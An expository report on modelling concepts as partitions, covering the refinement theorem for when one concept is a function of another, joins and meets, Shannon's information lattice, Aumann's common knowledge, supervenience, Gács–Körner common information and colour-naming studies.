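# Partition refinement and measurability as a test of whether one concept can be recovered from another

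## Concepts as partitions, and when one is a function of another

A concept can be modeled simply as a way of sorting things into groups. The concept "even" sorts the faces of a die into one group containing 2, 4 and 6 and another containing 1, 3 and 5. Mathematicians call a division of a set a partition if the groups do not overlap and together cover the whole set. Researchers in several fields have used partitions to model concepts, measurements and questions.

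Suppose two concepts sort the same things into groups. The model gives an exact way to ask whether a thing's group under the first determines its group under the second. A pond's exact temperature determines whether the pond is below freezing, so someone who knows the temperature can recover the coarser concept, but not vice versa. A short theorem gives the general condition for recovery. Claude Shannon came to the idea behind it through communication engineering and Robert Aumann through economics, and linguists and philosophers have their own versions.

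### States, functions and blocks

The state space Ω is the set of possible states. For one throw of a die, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. For a pond, it might contain every possible arrangement of the water. A function on Ω assigns one value to each state. The pond's temperature is such a function, and so is the answer to "is it below freezing point?", whose values are "yes" and "no". A concept C and a description F, such as the reading of an instrument, are both functions on Ω. Somebody knows the value of F and hopes to work out the value of C from it.

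Each function divides Ω into blocks, with two states in the same block when the function has the same value at both. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, describe this through measurement. A reading narrows the possible states to those in which the instrument would have shown it. Since the instrument shows exactly one reading in each state, the sets for different readings do not overlap, and together they cover Ω. Any partition also comes from a function, namely the one that sends each state to the block containing it. So a concept can be represented as either a function or a partition.

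Everyday classifications are partitions too. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (Yu, Mineyev and Varshney, 2018) gives the example of sorting vertebrates into fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, which ignores the difference between a penguin and an eagle.

Partition F refines partition C when every block of F lies inside one block of C. F is then the finer partition and C the coarser. For example, species refine genera, and genera refine families. In many pairs of partitions, though, neither refines the other. Yu and colleagues give the example of bats, dogs and eagles, where one partition groups bats with dogs as mammals and another groups bats with eagles as flying animals.

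Ellerman (2018), in *Counting Distinctions*, represents a partition as a list of the pairs of states it separates. F refines C exactly when F's list includes every pair on C's. Ellerman places finer partitions higher in the ordering, as this report does, and warns that much of the older literature reverses the order.

### The theorem and its proof

Let F be a function from a non-empty set Ω to a set Y, and let C be a function from Ω to a set Z. The following conditions are equivalent.

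1. Some function g from Y to Z satisfies C(ω) = g(F(ω)) at every state ω.
2. Whenever F(ω) = F(ω′), also C(ω) = C(ω′).
3. The partition of F refines the partition of C.

When they hold, C is recoverable from F, or C = g(F) for short.

To show that condition 1 implies condition 2, suppose that g exists and F(ω) = F(ω′). Then C(ω) = g(F(ω)) = g(F(ω′)) = C(ω′), because g gives the same output for the same input.

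Conversely, to show that condition 2 implies condition 1, we define g(y) for each y in Y. If F takes the value y at some state, we choose such a state ω and set g(y) = C(ω). The choice doesn't affect g(y), because any other such state ω′ has F(ω′) = F(ω), so C(ω′) = C(ω) by condition 2. If F never takes the value y, we set g(y) to any element of Z. Then, for any state ω, g(F(ω)) is the value of C at some state with the same F-value as ω, which equals C(ω) by condition 2.

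Conditions 2 and 3 are the same thing in different words. A block of F consists of all the states that share one value of F, and condition 2 requires them to share one value of C as well, which puts them all inside one block of C. ∎

In *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022) prove results about what computer programs reveal about their inputs. They state the same equivalence, with g as "postprocessing" applied to F's output.

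The function g is unique on the values that F takes. If g and h both recover C and y = F(ω), then g(y) = C(ω) = h(y). On every other element of Y, g is arbitrary, because F maps no state there. The library of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, has a definition that makes the same distinction. As listed on LeanSearch, a search site for that library, the function follows the recipe above on the values that F takes and uses an auxiliary function elsewhere, with a "junk value" suggested for users who do not care what it returns there. The freedom in choosing g is harmless as long as Ω contains every state that can occur.

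Condition 2 is useful because it lets us check pairs of states instead of searching through functions. A single pair that violates it rules out every g, including functions too complicated to write down.

### A die

Suppose a machine reads a die and shows only "low" for 1 or 2, "middle" for 3 or 4, and "high" for 5 or 6. Its partition of the die's outcomes is {1,2 | 3,4 | 5,6}.

| Face | F | At most 2? | Even? |
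|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | yes | no |
| 2 | low | yes | yes |
| 3 | middle | no | no |
| 4 | middle | no | yes |
| 5 | high | no | no |
| 6 | high | no | yes |

Only three pairs of faces share a reading, so only three pairs need checking. For "at most 2" the answers agree within each pair, and the function is

g(low) = yes, g(middle) = no, g(high) = no.

For "even" the faces 1 and 2 already settle the matter. Both give the reading "low". To be right about face 1, g(low) would have to be "no", and to be right about face 2 it would have to be "yes". No function has two values at one point, so no g exists. (The pairs 3, 4 and 5, 6 would have done just as well.)

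Ellerman's lists show that F fails to recover "even" because of which pairs of faces it separates, not how many. The six faces form 15 pairs. F separates 12 of them and "even" separates only 9, but those 9 include the three that F misses. F does recover "at most 2", because all 8 pairs which that concept separates are among F's 12. Of the 64 yes-or-no concepts that can be defined on the faces of a die, F recovers the 8 whose "yes" faces make up whole blocks of F, including the concept with no "yes" faces and the one with all six.

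This example also shows that g need not be unique. If the machine reports 1, 2 or 3 instead of the three words, on a display that can show any digit from 0 to 9, then seven digits never appear, and g can send each of them to "yes" or "no". So 2⁷ = 128 different functions recover "at most 2", and they all agree on every throw.

A description can fail the test and still help someone guess the concept. "At most 3" is not recoverable from F, because 3 and 4 share a reading, but the readings "low" and "high" each settle the question. With a fair die, someone who guesses from F will be right five times in six on average. The theorem also classes "even" as unrecoverable, but for that concept the same person will be right only half the time, which is no better than guessing without the reading.

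### Distinctions without names

"Even" and "odd" have the same partition, {2,4,6 | 1,3,5}. As functions they differ only in the labels on the blocks, since one has "yes" where the other has "no", so on the partition model they are one concept. Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with two small programs, one of which returns 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, while the other returns the words "Even" and "Odd". Anyone who has the output of one program can work out the output of the other. Yu and colleagues accept that a classifier which calls every man a woman and every woman a man has the same partition as one that is never wrong.

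If C is recoverable from F and F from C, then by the theorem each partition refines the other, so the two partitions are identical. The function g then matches the values of F one to one with those of C, so the two concepts differ only in the names of their values.

Shannon (1953), in *The lattice theory of information*, took this as a definition. Five years earlier, Shannon had shown how to measure the amount of information in a source by its entropy. But two sources can have the same entropy when, as Shannon wrote in a passage quoted by Hunt and colleagues, "certainly they are not producing the same information". For a fair die, "even" and "at most 3" each carry one bit, but neither can be recovered from the other. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023), in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, restate Shannon's proposal in modern terms and supply the proofs that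 the original lacked. They define the information in a variable as the class of all variables that a reversible recoding can turn it into. One class lies below another when its variables are functions of the other's variables. In this ordering, any two pieces of information have a combination and a common part.

The 1953 note had little influence for a long time. Hunt and colleagues count about 150 citations of it, a thousandth as many as for Shannon's 1948 theory, and relay a finding that all but ten of those were intended for the 1948 work. Computer security researchers later arrived at the same structure independently, more than once.

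Besides names, a partition leaves out borderline cases and better or worse examples of a concept, because each state belongs to exactly one block and counts there as much as any other. It also doesn't record how hard g is to compute. Hunt and colleagues describe a third program, which returns 1 for an even number and runs forever on an odd one. Its partition is the same as that of the first two programs, with "no output ever" as the second value. The function g therefore exists, but no computer can compute it, because however long someone waits for an answer on an odd number, they can never safely conclude that none is coming.

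### Knowledge and questions

Aumann's 1976 model of knowledge gives each person a partition of the possible states. At a state ω, the person cannot tell ω apart from the other states in its block, and so knows that an event has happened only if the whole block lies inside the event. When the face of the die is 5, a person who sees it through the machine above knows that it is more than 3. When the face is 4, the person does not know this, although it is true, because a face of 3 gives the same reading.

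This gives a state-by-state version of recoverability. A person with the description F may know the value of C at some states but not at others. C is recoverable from F exactly when the person knows the value of C at every state. Aumann used the model for a harder notion, common knowledge, in which two people each know something, each know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Linguists use the same structure to describe the meaning of questions. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* describes a family of theories on which a question means a partition of the possible worlds. Two worlds are in the same block when the question has the same true complete answer in both. The best known of these theories is Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's, from 1984. (A rival family takes the meaning of a question to be a set of basic answers.) Suppose three guests, including John, may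 or may not come to a party. The question "Who is coming?" divides the possibilities into eight blocks, and "Is John coming?" divides them into two. Each of the eight blocks lies inside one of the two, so the first partition refines the second, and a complete answer to the first question always gives a complete answer to the second. Groenendijk and Stokhof count this as entailment between questions. Here too the partition does not record the names of its blocks, so "Is the number even?" has the same meaning as "Is the number odd?", although a person who says yes to one should say no to the other.

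### Supervenience

In philosophy the same condition is called supervenience. One set of properties A supervenes on another set B when, in the slogan, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains it with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must share the original's size, weight and arrangement of colours, but it need not share its price, and El Greco did not paint it. So the arrangement of colours supervenes on a painting's microphysical properties, and authorship does not.

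Here Ω is the set of possible paintings and F is a complete microphysical description. The original and the forgery have the same F, but only the original was painted by El Greco, so "painted by El Greco" is not a function of F. This is the same reasoning that was applied to "even" using faces 1 and 2.

"No difference in C without a difference in F" is equivalent to condition 2, that sameness in F brings sameness in C, because each is the contrapositive of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* calls the second formulation determination and treats the two as ways of stating the same relation. By the theorem, then, how a thing is in respect of A is a function of how it is in respect of B.

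G. E. Moore used the idea of supervenience in 1922, well before philosophers settled on the term, when he wrote that two things cannot differ in quality without differing in their intrinsic nature. R. M. Hare applied the term to the relation between moral and natural properties in 1952. Donald Davidson brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1970 with the thesis that two events cannot be alike in every physical respect but differ in some mental respect.

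Much of the later argument is about the word "cannot", which amounts to the choice of Ω. If Ω contains only what the laws of nature allow, nearly everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes even followers of Descartes, who hold that mind and body are separate substances. If Ω contains everything possible in the widest sense, some philosophers disagree, because they think a being could be physically just like a conscious person and have no experience at all. F and C are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on whether Ω contains such a being.

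A true supervenience claim neither explains the A-properties nor reduces them to the B-properties. Any property supervenes on its own absence, so "odd" is recoverable from "not odd", but not being odd does not explain being odd. A concept with the same value at every state passes condition 2 whatever F is, so being identical with oneself supervenes on being an antique. The surface area and volume of a perfect sphere are each a function of the other, whereas explanations are supposed to run one way. In metals at a given temperature, electrical and thermal conductivity rise and fall together by a law of physics. Each is recoverable from the other, but the explanation lies in the law. There can be a function from B to A because B produces A, because A produces B, or because both come from some third thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats a supervenience claim as a statement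 that properties vary together, which leaves the reason still to be found. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, philosophers who want to express real dependence are now more likely to appeal to grounding, the relation that holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another.

Recoverability doesn't guarantee a definition either, because a definition is a finite expression in some language, and g may be just an infinite table. Let Ω be the whole numbers and let F map each number to itself, which is the finest possible description. Every concept on Ω is then recoverable from F. But there are uncountably many ways to divide the whole numbers into two groups, and any language has only countably many finite expressions, so most of these concepts have no definition.

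Even when the predicates are few and simple, one can supervene on another in a theory that does not define it in terms of the other. Humberstone's *Note on Supervenience and Definability* (1998) applies supervenience to predicates within a logical theory and shows that it coincides with a relation already known from the study of definability. Suppose a theory's only axiom is that if two things are both red or both not red, then they are both beautiful or both not beautiful. The axiom holds in a world where the beautiful things are exactly the red ones, in a world where they are exactly the things that are not red, in a world where everything is beautiful, and in a world where nothing is. Within each world beauty is a function of redness, but the theory does not settle which function it is.

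The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's distinction between weak and strong supervenience reflects the same difference. Weak supervenience compares only things in the same world, so each world can have its own g. Strong supervenience also compares things across worlds, so a single g must work for every world. Hare and Davidson both said they had meant only the weak kind.

### Human concepts and the inside of an AI system

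A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to an output. Researchers want to know whether they can recover a human concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations. Here Ω is the set of possible inputs, F is the activations and C is the human concept. Researchers usually use a probe, a small model they train to produce C from F, so a probe is a candidate for g.

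A probe can fail for two reasons. If two inputs produce identical activations but differ in the concept, no probe can identify the concept correctly on both, however large it is and however much data it has. If there is no such pair, then by the theorem a correct g exists, and a probe's failure shows only that the search did not find it. But this g may be just a table of inputs and answers, and its existence is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

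## Two gauges on one machine: joining and intersecting concepts

A machine has six possible states, numbered 1 to 6, and two gauges. Gauge P shows "low" in states 1 and 2, "middle" in 3 and 4, and "high" in 5 and 6, so it has the same partition as the reading of the die. Gauge Q shows one of four letters: a in state 1, b in state 2, c in states 3 and 5, and d in states 4 and 6. As partitions,

P = {1,2 | 3,4 | 5,6} and Q = {1 | 2 | 3,5 | 4,6}.

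Neither partition refines the other, because P lumps together 1 and 2, which Q separates, and Q lumps together 3 and 5, which P separates. The join, written P ∨ Q, is the partition that gives the concepts a person can recover by reading both gauges. The meet, written P ∧ Q, is the partition that gives the concepts a person can recover whichever gauge they read.

### Computing them

Someone who reads both gauges knows which block of P and which block of Q contain the state, so they know it lies in the overlap of the two. The blocks of the join are the nonempty overlaps. This table places each state in the row of its P-reading and the column of its Q-reading.

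| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1 | 2 | | |
| middle | | | 3 | 4 |
| high | | | 5 | 6 |

Six of the twelve combinations of readings occur, each in exactly one state. So P ∨ Q = {1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6}, and the two gauges together identify the state.

For the meet, suppose a concept C is recoverable from P alone and also from Q alone. P lumps 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, so C must give 3 and 4 the same value, and likewise 5 and 6. Q lumps 3 with 5, so all four states must share one value. States 1 and 2 share a value because of P, but it can differ from the value of the other four. In general, we link two states whenever they share a block in either partition, and each block of the meet contains all the states connected by a chain of links. In graph theory, these blocks are called connected components. Here, P ∧ Q = {1,2 | 3,4,5,6}.

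The meet is also visible in the table. States in the same row or column are linked, and the filled cells fall into two rectangles with no row or column in common. Delsol and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It starts from one row, marks every column where that row has a filled cell, then every row where those columns have one, and continues until it finds nothing new. Then it starts again from an unmarked row. It also reorders the rows and columns so that the linked cells form blocks down the diagonal. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the total number of rows and columns, so even large tables are manageable.

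### Why they are the right bounds

The join is the coarsest partition that refines both P and Q. It does refine both, because each overlap lies inside one block of P and one block of Q. Now let R be any partition that refines both. Each block of R lies inside a block of P and inside a block of Q, so it lies inside their overlap, which is a block of P ∨ Q. Hence R refines P ∨ Q. ∎

The meet is the finest partition that both P and Q refine. P refines it, because the recipe links all the states in a block of P to one another and so puts them in one component, and the same goes for Q. Now let N be any partition that both P and Q refine. Two linked states share a block of P or a block of Q, and therefore share a block of N. Following a chain of links never leaves that block of N, so each component lies inside a single block of N. Hence P ∧ Q refines N. ∎

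By the theorem on recoverability, a concept is recoverable from the two readings together exactly when P ∨ Q refines it, and from each reading alone exactly when P ∧ Q refines it. Of the 64 yes-or-no concepts on the six states, P alone recovers 8 and Q alone recovers 16. Only 4 are recoverable from each gauge alone: "at most 2", its negation, and the two concepts that have the same answer for every state. So 20 concepts are recoverable from at least one gauge alone, and the other 44 need both. One of the 44 is "is the state 3?", since P does not separate 3 from 4 and Q does not separate 3 from 5.

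In Ellerman's lists of separated pairs, the join's list is the union of the lists of P and Q, but the meet's list is usually shorter than their intersection. Of the 15 pairs of states, P separates 12, Q separates 13, and 10 are on both lists. The meet separates only 8, leaving out {3, 6} and {4, 5}. Each gauge gives different readings in states 3 and 6, yet no concept recoverable from each gauge alone can tell those states apart, because 3 shares a P-reading with 4, and 4 shares a Q-reading with 6. Ellerman proves that any two partitions with more than one block each have some separated pair in common, even when their meet separates nothing.

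(Authors who use the reversed ordering swap the names, so that their "join" is the meet here.)

### Total and common information

In a 1953 note, Shannon applied the same two operations to sources of messages. The join of two sources is their total information, and the meet is their common information. He wanted a theory for networks in which several sources operate at once. Li and Chong (2007) explain in *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* that refinement matters there because the output of any deterministic coding device is a function of its input, so the device can only coarsen what it receives. If a relay station receives both gauge readings, it can pass on any function of P ∨ Q. If two stations receive one reading each and have no contact, their messages are guaranteed to match only if the message is a function of P ∧ Q.

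The total information of X and Y is just the pair (X, Y). Shannon did not spell out how to find their common information. Delsol and colleagues construct it using chains, a method they take from a 1973 paper by Peter Gács and János Körner.

They also let us find what a gauge leaves out. Given P, we want a description Z that completes P without repeating anything P already gives, which means that P ∨ Z separates every state and P ∧ Z separates none. We number the states within each block of P and let Z be the number. Numbering them in order makes Z the partition into odd and even states. Q also completes P, but it uses four readings and repeats part of what P shows, namely whether the state is at most 2. Z is not unique, since reversing the numbers in the block {3,4} gives {1,4,5 | 2,3,6}, which works equally well.

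### Common knowledge

Suppose Ann reads gauge P, Ben reads gauge Q, and each knows how both gauges work. The machine is in state 3. Ann sees "middle" and knows the state is 3 or 4. Ben sees c and knows it is 3 or 5. Both therefore know that the state is not 6. But Ann has to allow for state 4, in which Ben would see d and could not rule out 6, so she does not know that Ben knows this. Ben doesn't know that Ann knows it either, because in state 5 Ann would see "high".

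With "the state is at least 3" there is no such gap, and Ann and Ben have common knowledge of it. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defines an event as common knowledge at a state when the event contains the block of the meet containing that state. Aumann proves that this matches the informal idea of an endless series of "knows that". Ann knows an event E when E contains Ann's block, and knows that Ben knows E when E contains every block of Ben's that overlaps Ann's. One more "knows that" adds every block of Ann's that overlaps those, and so on. All these statements are true exactly when E contains every state reachable through a chain of overlapping blocks, and those states form a block of the meet.

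The definition assumes that Ann knows Ben's partition and Ben knows Ann's. Aumann does not consider this a real restriction, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in that state.

The best-known consequence is that people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose Ann and Ben assign the same probabilities to the states before reading their gauges, and suppose it is common knowledge that Ann now gives an event A the probability q and that Ben gives it the probability r. Let B be the block of the meet that contains the true state. B is made up of whole blocks of Ann's partition, and in each of them Ann's probability for A is q, since otherwise that probability would not be common knowledge. Averaging over those blocks, the probability of A given B is q. B is also made up of whole blocks of Ben's partition, so by the same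 reasoning the probability of A given B is r. Hence q = r. ∎

Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, in which Ann has the partition {1,2 | 3,4}, Ben has {1,2,3 | 4}, and A is the event {1,4}. In state 1, Ann gives A the probability 1/2, Ben gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. The meet has only one block, because Ben's block {1,2,3} overlaps both of Ann's, so Ben's number is not common knowledge. Ben cannot rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

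If Ann and Ben tell each other their probabilities, the difference disappears. When Ben announces 1/3, both can rule out state 4. Ann still says 1/2. In state 3, A would now be impossible and Ann would say 0, so Ben rules out state 3 as well and moves to 1/2. Each announcement refines the listener's partition, and the theorem implies that such an exchange continues until the two probabilities are equal.

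### The lattice of partitions

The partitions of Ω form a lattice, which is an ordering in which every two members have a join and a meet. In the top partition each state has its own block, so every concept on Ω is recoverable from it. In the bottom partition all the states share one block, so only concepts with the same value in every state are recoverable.

The number of partitions, called a Bell number, grows quickly with the number of states. To count the partitions of four states, we can choose which of states 1, 2 and 3 to leave out of state 4's block and then partition the ones left out. Leaving out none gives 1 partition. Leaving out one gives 3, because there are three ways to choose it. Leaving out two gives 3 × 2 = 6, because there are three ways to choose the pair and two ways to partition it. Leaving out all three gives 5, the number of partitions of three states. The total is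 15. The same method gives 52 for five states, 203 for six and 115,975 for ten.

Most pairs in the lattice are incomparable. P refines 5 partitions, one for each way of merging its three blocks, and 8 partitions refine P, one for each choice of which blocks to split. Both counts include P itself, so P is comparable with only 5 + 8 − 1 = 12 of the 203 partitions.

### Two coins and a concept that neither shares

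Toss two fair coins. Let Y be the face of the first coin and Z the face of the second, and let X be whether the faces differ. Computer scientists call X the XOR, or "exclusive or", of Y and Z. Writing H for heads and T for tails, the partitions of the four states are

Y = {HH, HT | TH, TT}, Z = {HH, TH | HT, TT}, X = {HH, TT | HT, TH}.

Any two of these determine the third, so the join of any two is the top of the lattice. The meet of any two is the bottom. For example, X links HH to TT and HT to TH, and Y links HH to HT, so together they connect all four states. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) identifies the resulting five-member lattice as the "diamond", with three incomparable members between a top and a bottom.

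For sets, A ∩ (B ∪ C) is always the same as (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C). This is the distributive law, and it allows us to find what A shares with a combination by finding what it shares with each part. The corresponding law for partitions fails for the coins:

X ∧ (Y ∨ Z) = X, but (X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Z) = the partition with one block.

X shares nothing with Y and nothing with Z, but it shares everything with the two together.

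So it is a mistake to picture concepts as overlapping regions, with the join as their union and the meet as their overlap. A region that overlaps neither of two others cannot lie inside their union. Using area to represent amounts of information doesn't help. Each of X, Y and Z carries one bit, no two have any mutual information, and together they carry two bits. Three separate regions of area 1 would cover an area of 3. For the total to be 2 with pairwise overlaps of zero, the region where all three overlap needs an area of −1. Gottwald and Braun object to such diagrams partly because of these negative regions and partly because the diagrams encourage people to treat amounts of information as parts of a whole.

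Ellerman's lists show where the picture fails. The lists are ordinary sets of pairs, so they obey the distributive law. X and Y both separate HH from TH and HT from TT, so the overlap of their lists consists of those two pairs. But this overlap is not the list of any concept, because no partition separates exactly those two pairs. Such a partition would have to keep HH with HT and HT with TH, which would also put HH with TH.

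This is not specific to XOR. Li and Chong point out that every finite lattice has a copy inside the lattice of partitions of some finite set. The only laws that hold for all partitions are therefore those that hold for all lattices, and distributivity isn't one of them. In practice, checking descriptions one at a time can miss a concept completely, because a concept that can't be recovered from Y or Z alone may still be recoverable from the pair.

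### Knowing about the state and knowing about X

Someone who sees only the first coin can rule out half the states but learns nothing about X, because the faces are still as likely to differ as to match. Gottwald and Braun separate these two kinds of knowledge by giving every observation Y two partitions. The observation partition is the ordinary one. The distribution partition groups together all values of Y that leave X with the same probabilities, so it depends on the choice of X and is either coarser than the observation partition or equal to it.

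For the coins, the distribution partitions of Y and Z each have one block, so their join does too. But the distribution partition of the pair (Y, Z) is the partition of X, because someone who sees both coins knows whether they differ. The join of observation partitions always equals the partition of the joint observation, but this need not hold for distribution partitions. Gottwald and Braun call the resulting gain synergy.

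Each step is measured by how much it lowers the smallest achievable average loss when predicting X. With a suitable loss, the result is in bits. The step from no knowledge to the meet of the distribution partitions gives the redundant information, which is available from either observation. The step from the meet to the join gives the complementary information, and the step from the join to the joint observation gives the synergy. For XOR, the entire one bit is synergy. If X is the pair of faces, all of the information is complementary, and if Y and Z are identical copies of X, all of it is redundant.

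The machine with two gauges combines two of these kinds. Suppose its six states are equally likely, and let X be "the state is 3 or 6". X is false if the first gauge reads "low", and has probability 1/2 if it reads "middle" or "high". On the second gauge, X is false at a or b and has probability 1/2 at c or d. So the distribution partitions of P and Q are both {1,2 | 3,4,5,6}. Before anyone reads a gauge, the uncertainty about X is 0.918 bits. Either gauge alone removes 0.252 bits of this, and the probability that the second gauge alone gives X adds nothing, because it always matches the first's. The remaining 0.667 bits are synergy. Inside {3,4,5,6} the gauges behave like the two coins, and X is true when "middle" appears with c or "high" appears with d.

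In this example, the distribution partition of the joint reading, {3,6 | 1,2,4,5}, does not even refine {1,2 | 3,4,5,6}. Someone who knows that X is false no longer needs to distinguish state 1 from state 4. Gottwald and Braun nevertheless prove that the joint observation predicts X at least as well as the join of the separate distribution partitions under any loss.

### A meet that one rare error destroys

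Now let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of it that is wrong 1% of the time. The four states 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is X and the second is Y, have probabilities 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495. Someone who learns Y is nearly sure of X, and the uncertainty about X falls from 1 bit to about 0.08. The difference, about 0.92 bits, is the mutual information of X and Y.

Their meet is trivial because X links 00 to 01, and Y links 01 to 11 and 00 to 10, which puts all four states in one block. A concept that can be recovered from X alone and also from Y alone must therefore have the same value in every state. If the copies never disagreed, 01 and 10 would not be possible states, nothing would link 00 to 11, and the meet would carry one bit. So the common information is 1 bit when the error rate is zero and 0 bits at any positive rate below one half, however small.

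The meet depends only on which combinations of values have a nonzero probability, not on how large that probability is. For variables with 1,024 equally likely values, an arbitrarily small error can therefore eliminate ten bits of common information. Delsol and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest flaw in Shannon's theory. The join is much more stable. Under Shannon's distance between variables, which adds the uncertainty left in each once the other is known, small changes in X and Y move their join by no more than the sum of the two changes.

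The same thing can happen to the gauges. With six equally likely states, P ∧ Q carries 0.918 bits, and so does the mutual information of P and Q. This equality is unusual. Delsol and colleagues prove that the meet never carries more than the mutual information, and that the two are equal only when the variables are independent within each block of the meet. The machine satisfies that condition, since within {3,4,5,6} knowing P's reading doesn't help predict Q's. If we add a seventh state, with probability 0.001, in which P shows "low" and Q shows c, the mutual information falls only slightly, to 0.909 bits. But the new state links the two blocks of the meet, so the common information carried by P ∧ Q falls to zero.

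A natural hope is that long runs would average out the errors. Gács and Körner studied this in the 1973 paper, whose title is *Common information is far less than mutual information*. Ann receives a long run of values of X, and Ben receives the corresponding run of Y. Each computes something from their own run, without talking to the other. Their answers have to agree with a probability that approaches 1 as the runs get longer, and should carry as many bits per position as possible. The best achievable rate is now called the Gács–Körner common information. (Gács and Körner counted the possible values of the answer. The version based on entropy is due to Csiszár and Narayan, according to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022).)

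With a 1% error rate, Ann and Ben can't simply report their runs, because two runs of 100 bits match completely only 37% of the time. Taking a majority vote over a long run is worse than reporting a single bit, because the two majorities differ about 6% of the time. Many votes are close enough for a few errors to tip them. Gács and Körner proved that no cleverer method achieves a positive rate. In general, the best rate is the entropy of the meet. Banerjee (2014) writes in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* that allowing long runs and vanishing errors is no better than demanding perfect agreement.

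The original proof relied on deep theorems about random processes. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives a simpler one that again uses chains of links. Let W be a quantity such that knowing both X and Y gives no more information about W than knowing either one alone. In the table with the values of X as rows and the values of Y as columns, W then has the same probabilities in all the possible cells of any one row or column. If steps along rows and columns connect all the possible cells, W has the same probabilities in all of them, so neither X nor Y gives any information about it. The rest of the proof shows that a method that succeeded on long runs would yield such a W for a single pair, and that this W would carry information about X and Y, which is impossible when all the possible cells are connected.

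The 0.92 bits of mutual information measure how much communication is saved by having the noisy copy. If Ben already has it, Ann needs to send only about 0.08 bits per position, instead of 1, for Ben to recover X over a long run. But Li and Chong call "mutual information" a misnomer, because it does not correspond to any member of the lattice. There may be no concept carrying that amount of information that can be recovered from each variable.

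This has caused trouble for measures of redundancy. Griffith and colleagues proposed defining the redundant information in several predictors through their meet, but Banerjee found that this gives zero for most distributions of interest, even when the predictors overlap in what they reveal about the target. Gottwald and Braun's redundant information is also based on a meet and has the same weakness. If Y is an exact copy of a fair bit X and Z is a copy with 1% errors, their measure assigns Y and Z no redundancy about X.

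Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure in 1975. It is the smallest amount of information that a third variable W can carry about the pair X and Y, given that X and Y must be independent once W is known. For the noisy copies, W can be a hidden fair bit from which X and Y each differ, independently, about 0.5% of the time, and Wyner's measure is about 0.99 bits. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out that a small change in the probabilities changes Wyner's quantity only slightly, whereas the Gács–Körner quantity can jump. But Wyner's W need not be a function of X or of Y. In this example, Ann and Ben cannot recover the hidden bit with certainty even by combining their copies.

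## Colour words in different languages

The two gauges read the same six states, so their partitions were easy to compare. To compare the colour words of two languages this way, we need one set of colours that speakers of both have named, which the World Color Survey provides.

### 330 chips

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that universal constraints govern how languages name colours, and that languages gain basic colour words in a partly fixed order. Their evidence came largely from the written languages of industrialised societies. According to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*, researchers carried out the survey to investigate both claims in 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers of each.

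Every speaker named 330 colour chips. Kay and Regier (2003) describe the set as 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, all at the highest available saturation, plus 10 neutral chips. Speakers also pointed out the best example of each colour word in their language.

Here Ω is the set of chips, and a language's colour vocabulary is a function from chips to words. Speakers of a language do not always agree on a chip's name, so researchers often give each chip its most common name and call the resulting partition a mode map. English has 11 basic colour words, while Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, list four West African languages in the survey whose colour words centre only on black, white and red. The chips are a coarse sample, since Briscoe notes that people with normal colour vision can tell apart about two million shades.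 Two languages therefore have the same partition of the chips if their boundaries differ only in where they fall between the same neighbouring chips.

### Two Russian words for blue

Russian has no basic word for blue in general. Its speakers must choose between *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. These two words roughly split the block of chips that English speakers call "blue", so the English word can be recovered from the Russian one by setting g(siniy) = g(goluboy) = blue. Someone who hears only "blue" can't tell which Russian word applies.

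The split is only rough, though, and refinement fails if Russian speakers call even one chip goluboy that English speakers call green.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether having two words for blue changes how people see the colours. They used 20 blues running from light to dark. Participants saw one square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two matched it exactly. The wrong square was two steps away in the series on hard trials and four on easy ones. Afterwards, Russian speakers sorted the 20 colours into goluboy and siniy, and English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue, which gave the researchers each person's own boundary. They analysed data from 21 speakers of each language.

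Participants did the matching once with no other task, once while remembering a pattern of shaded squares, and once while silently rehearsing eight digits. The table gives average response times in milliseconds on the hard trials. "Across" means the two colours fell on different sides of the participant's boundary, or one lay on it.

| Other task | Russian, across | Russian, same side | English, across | English, same side |
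|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

When they had no other task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster if the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary than if they fell on the same side. This advantage remained when they had to remember a pattern but disappeared when they rehearsed digits, which suggests that they were using the words while they looked. English speakers showed no reliable advantage, and neither group showed one on easy trials.

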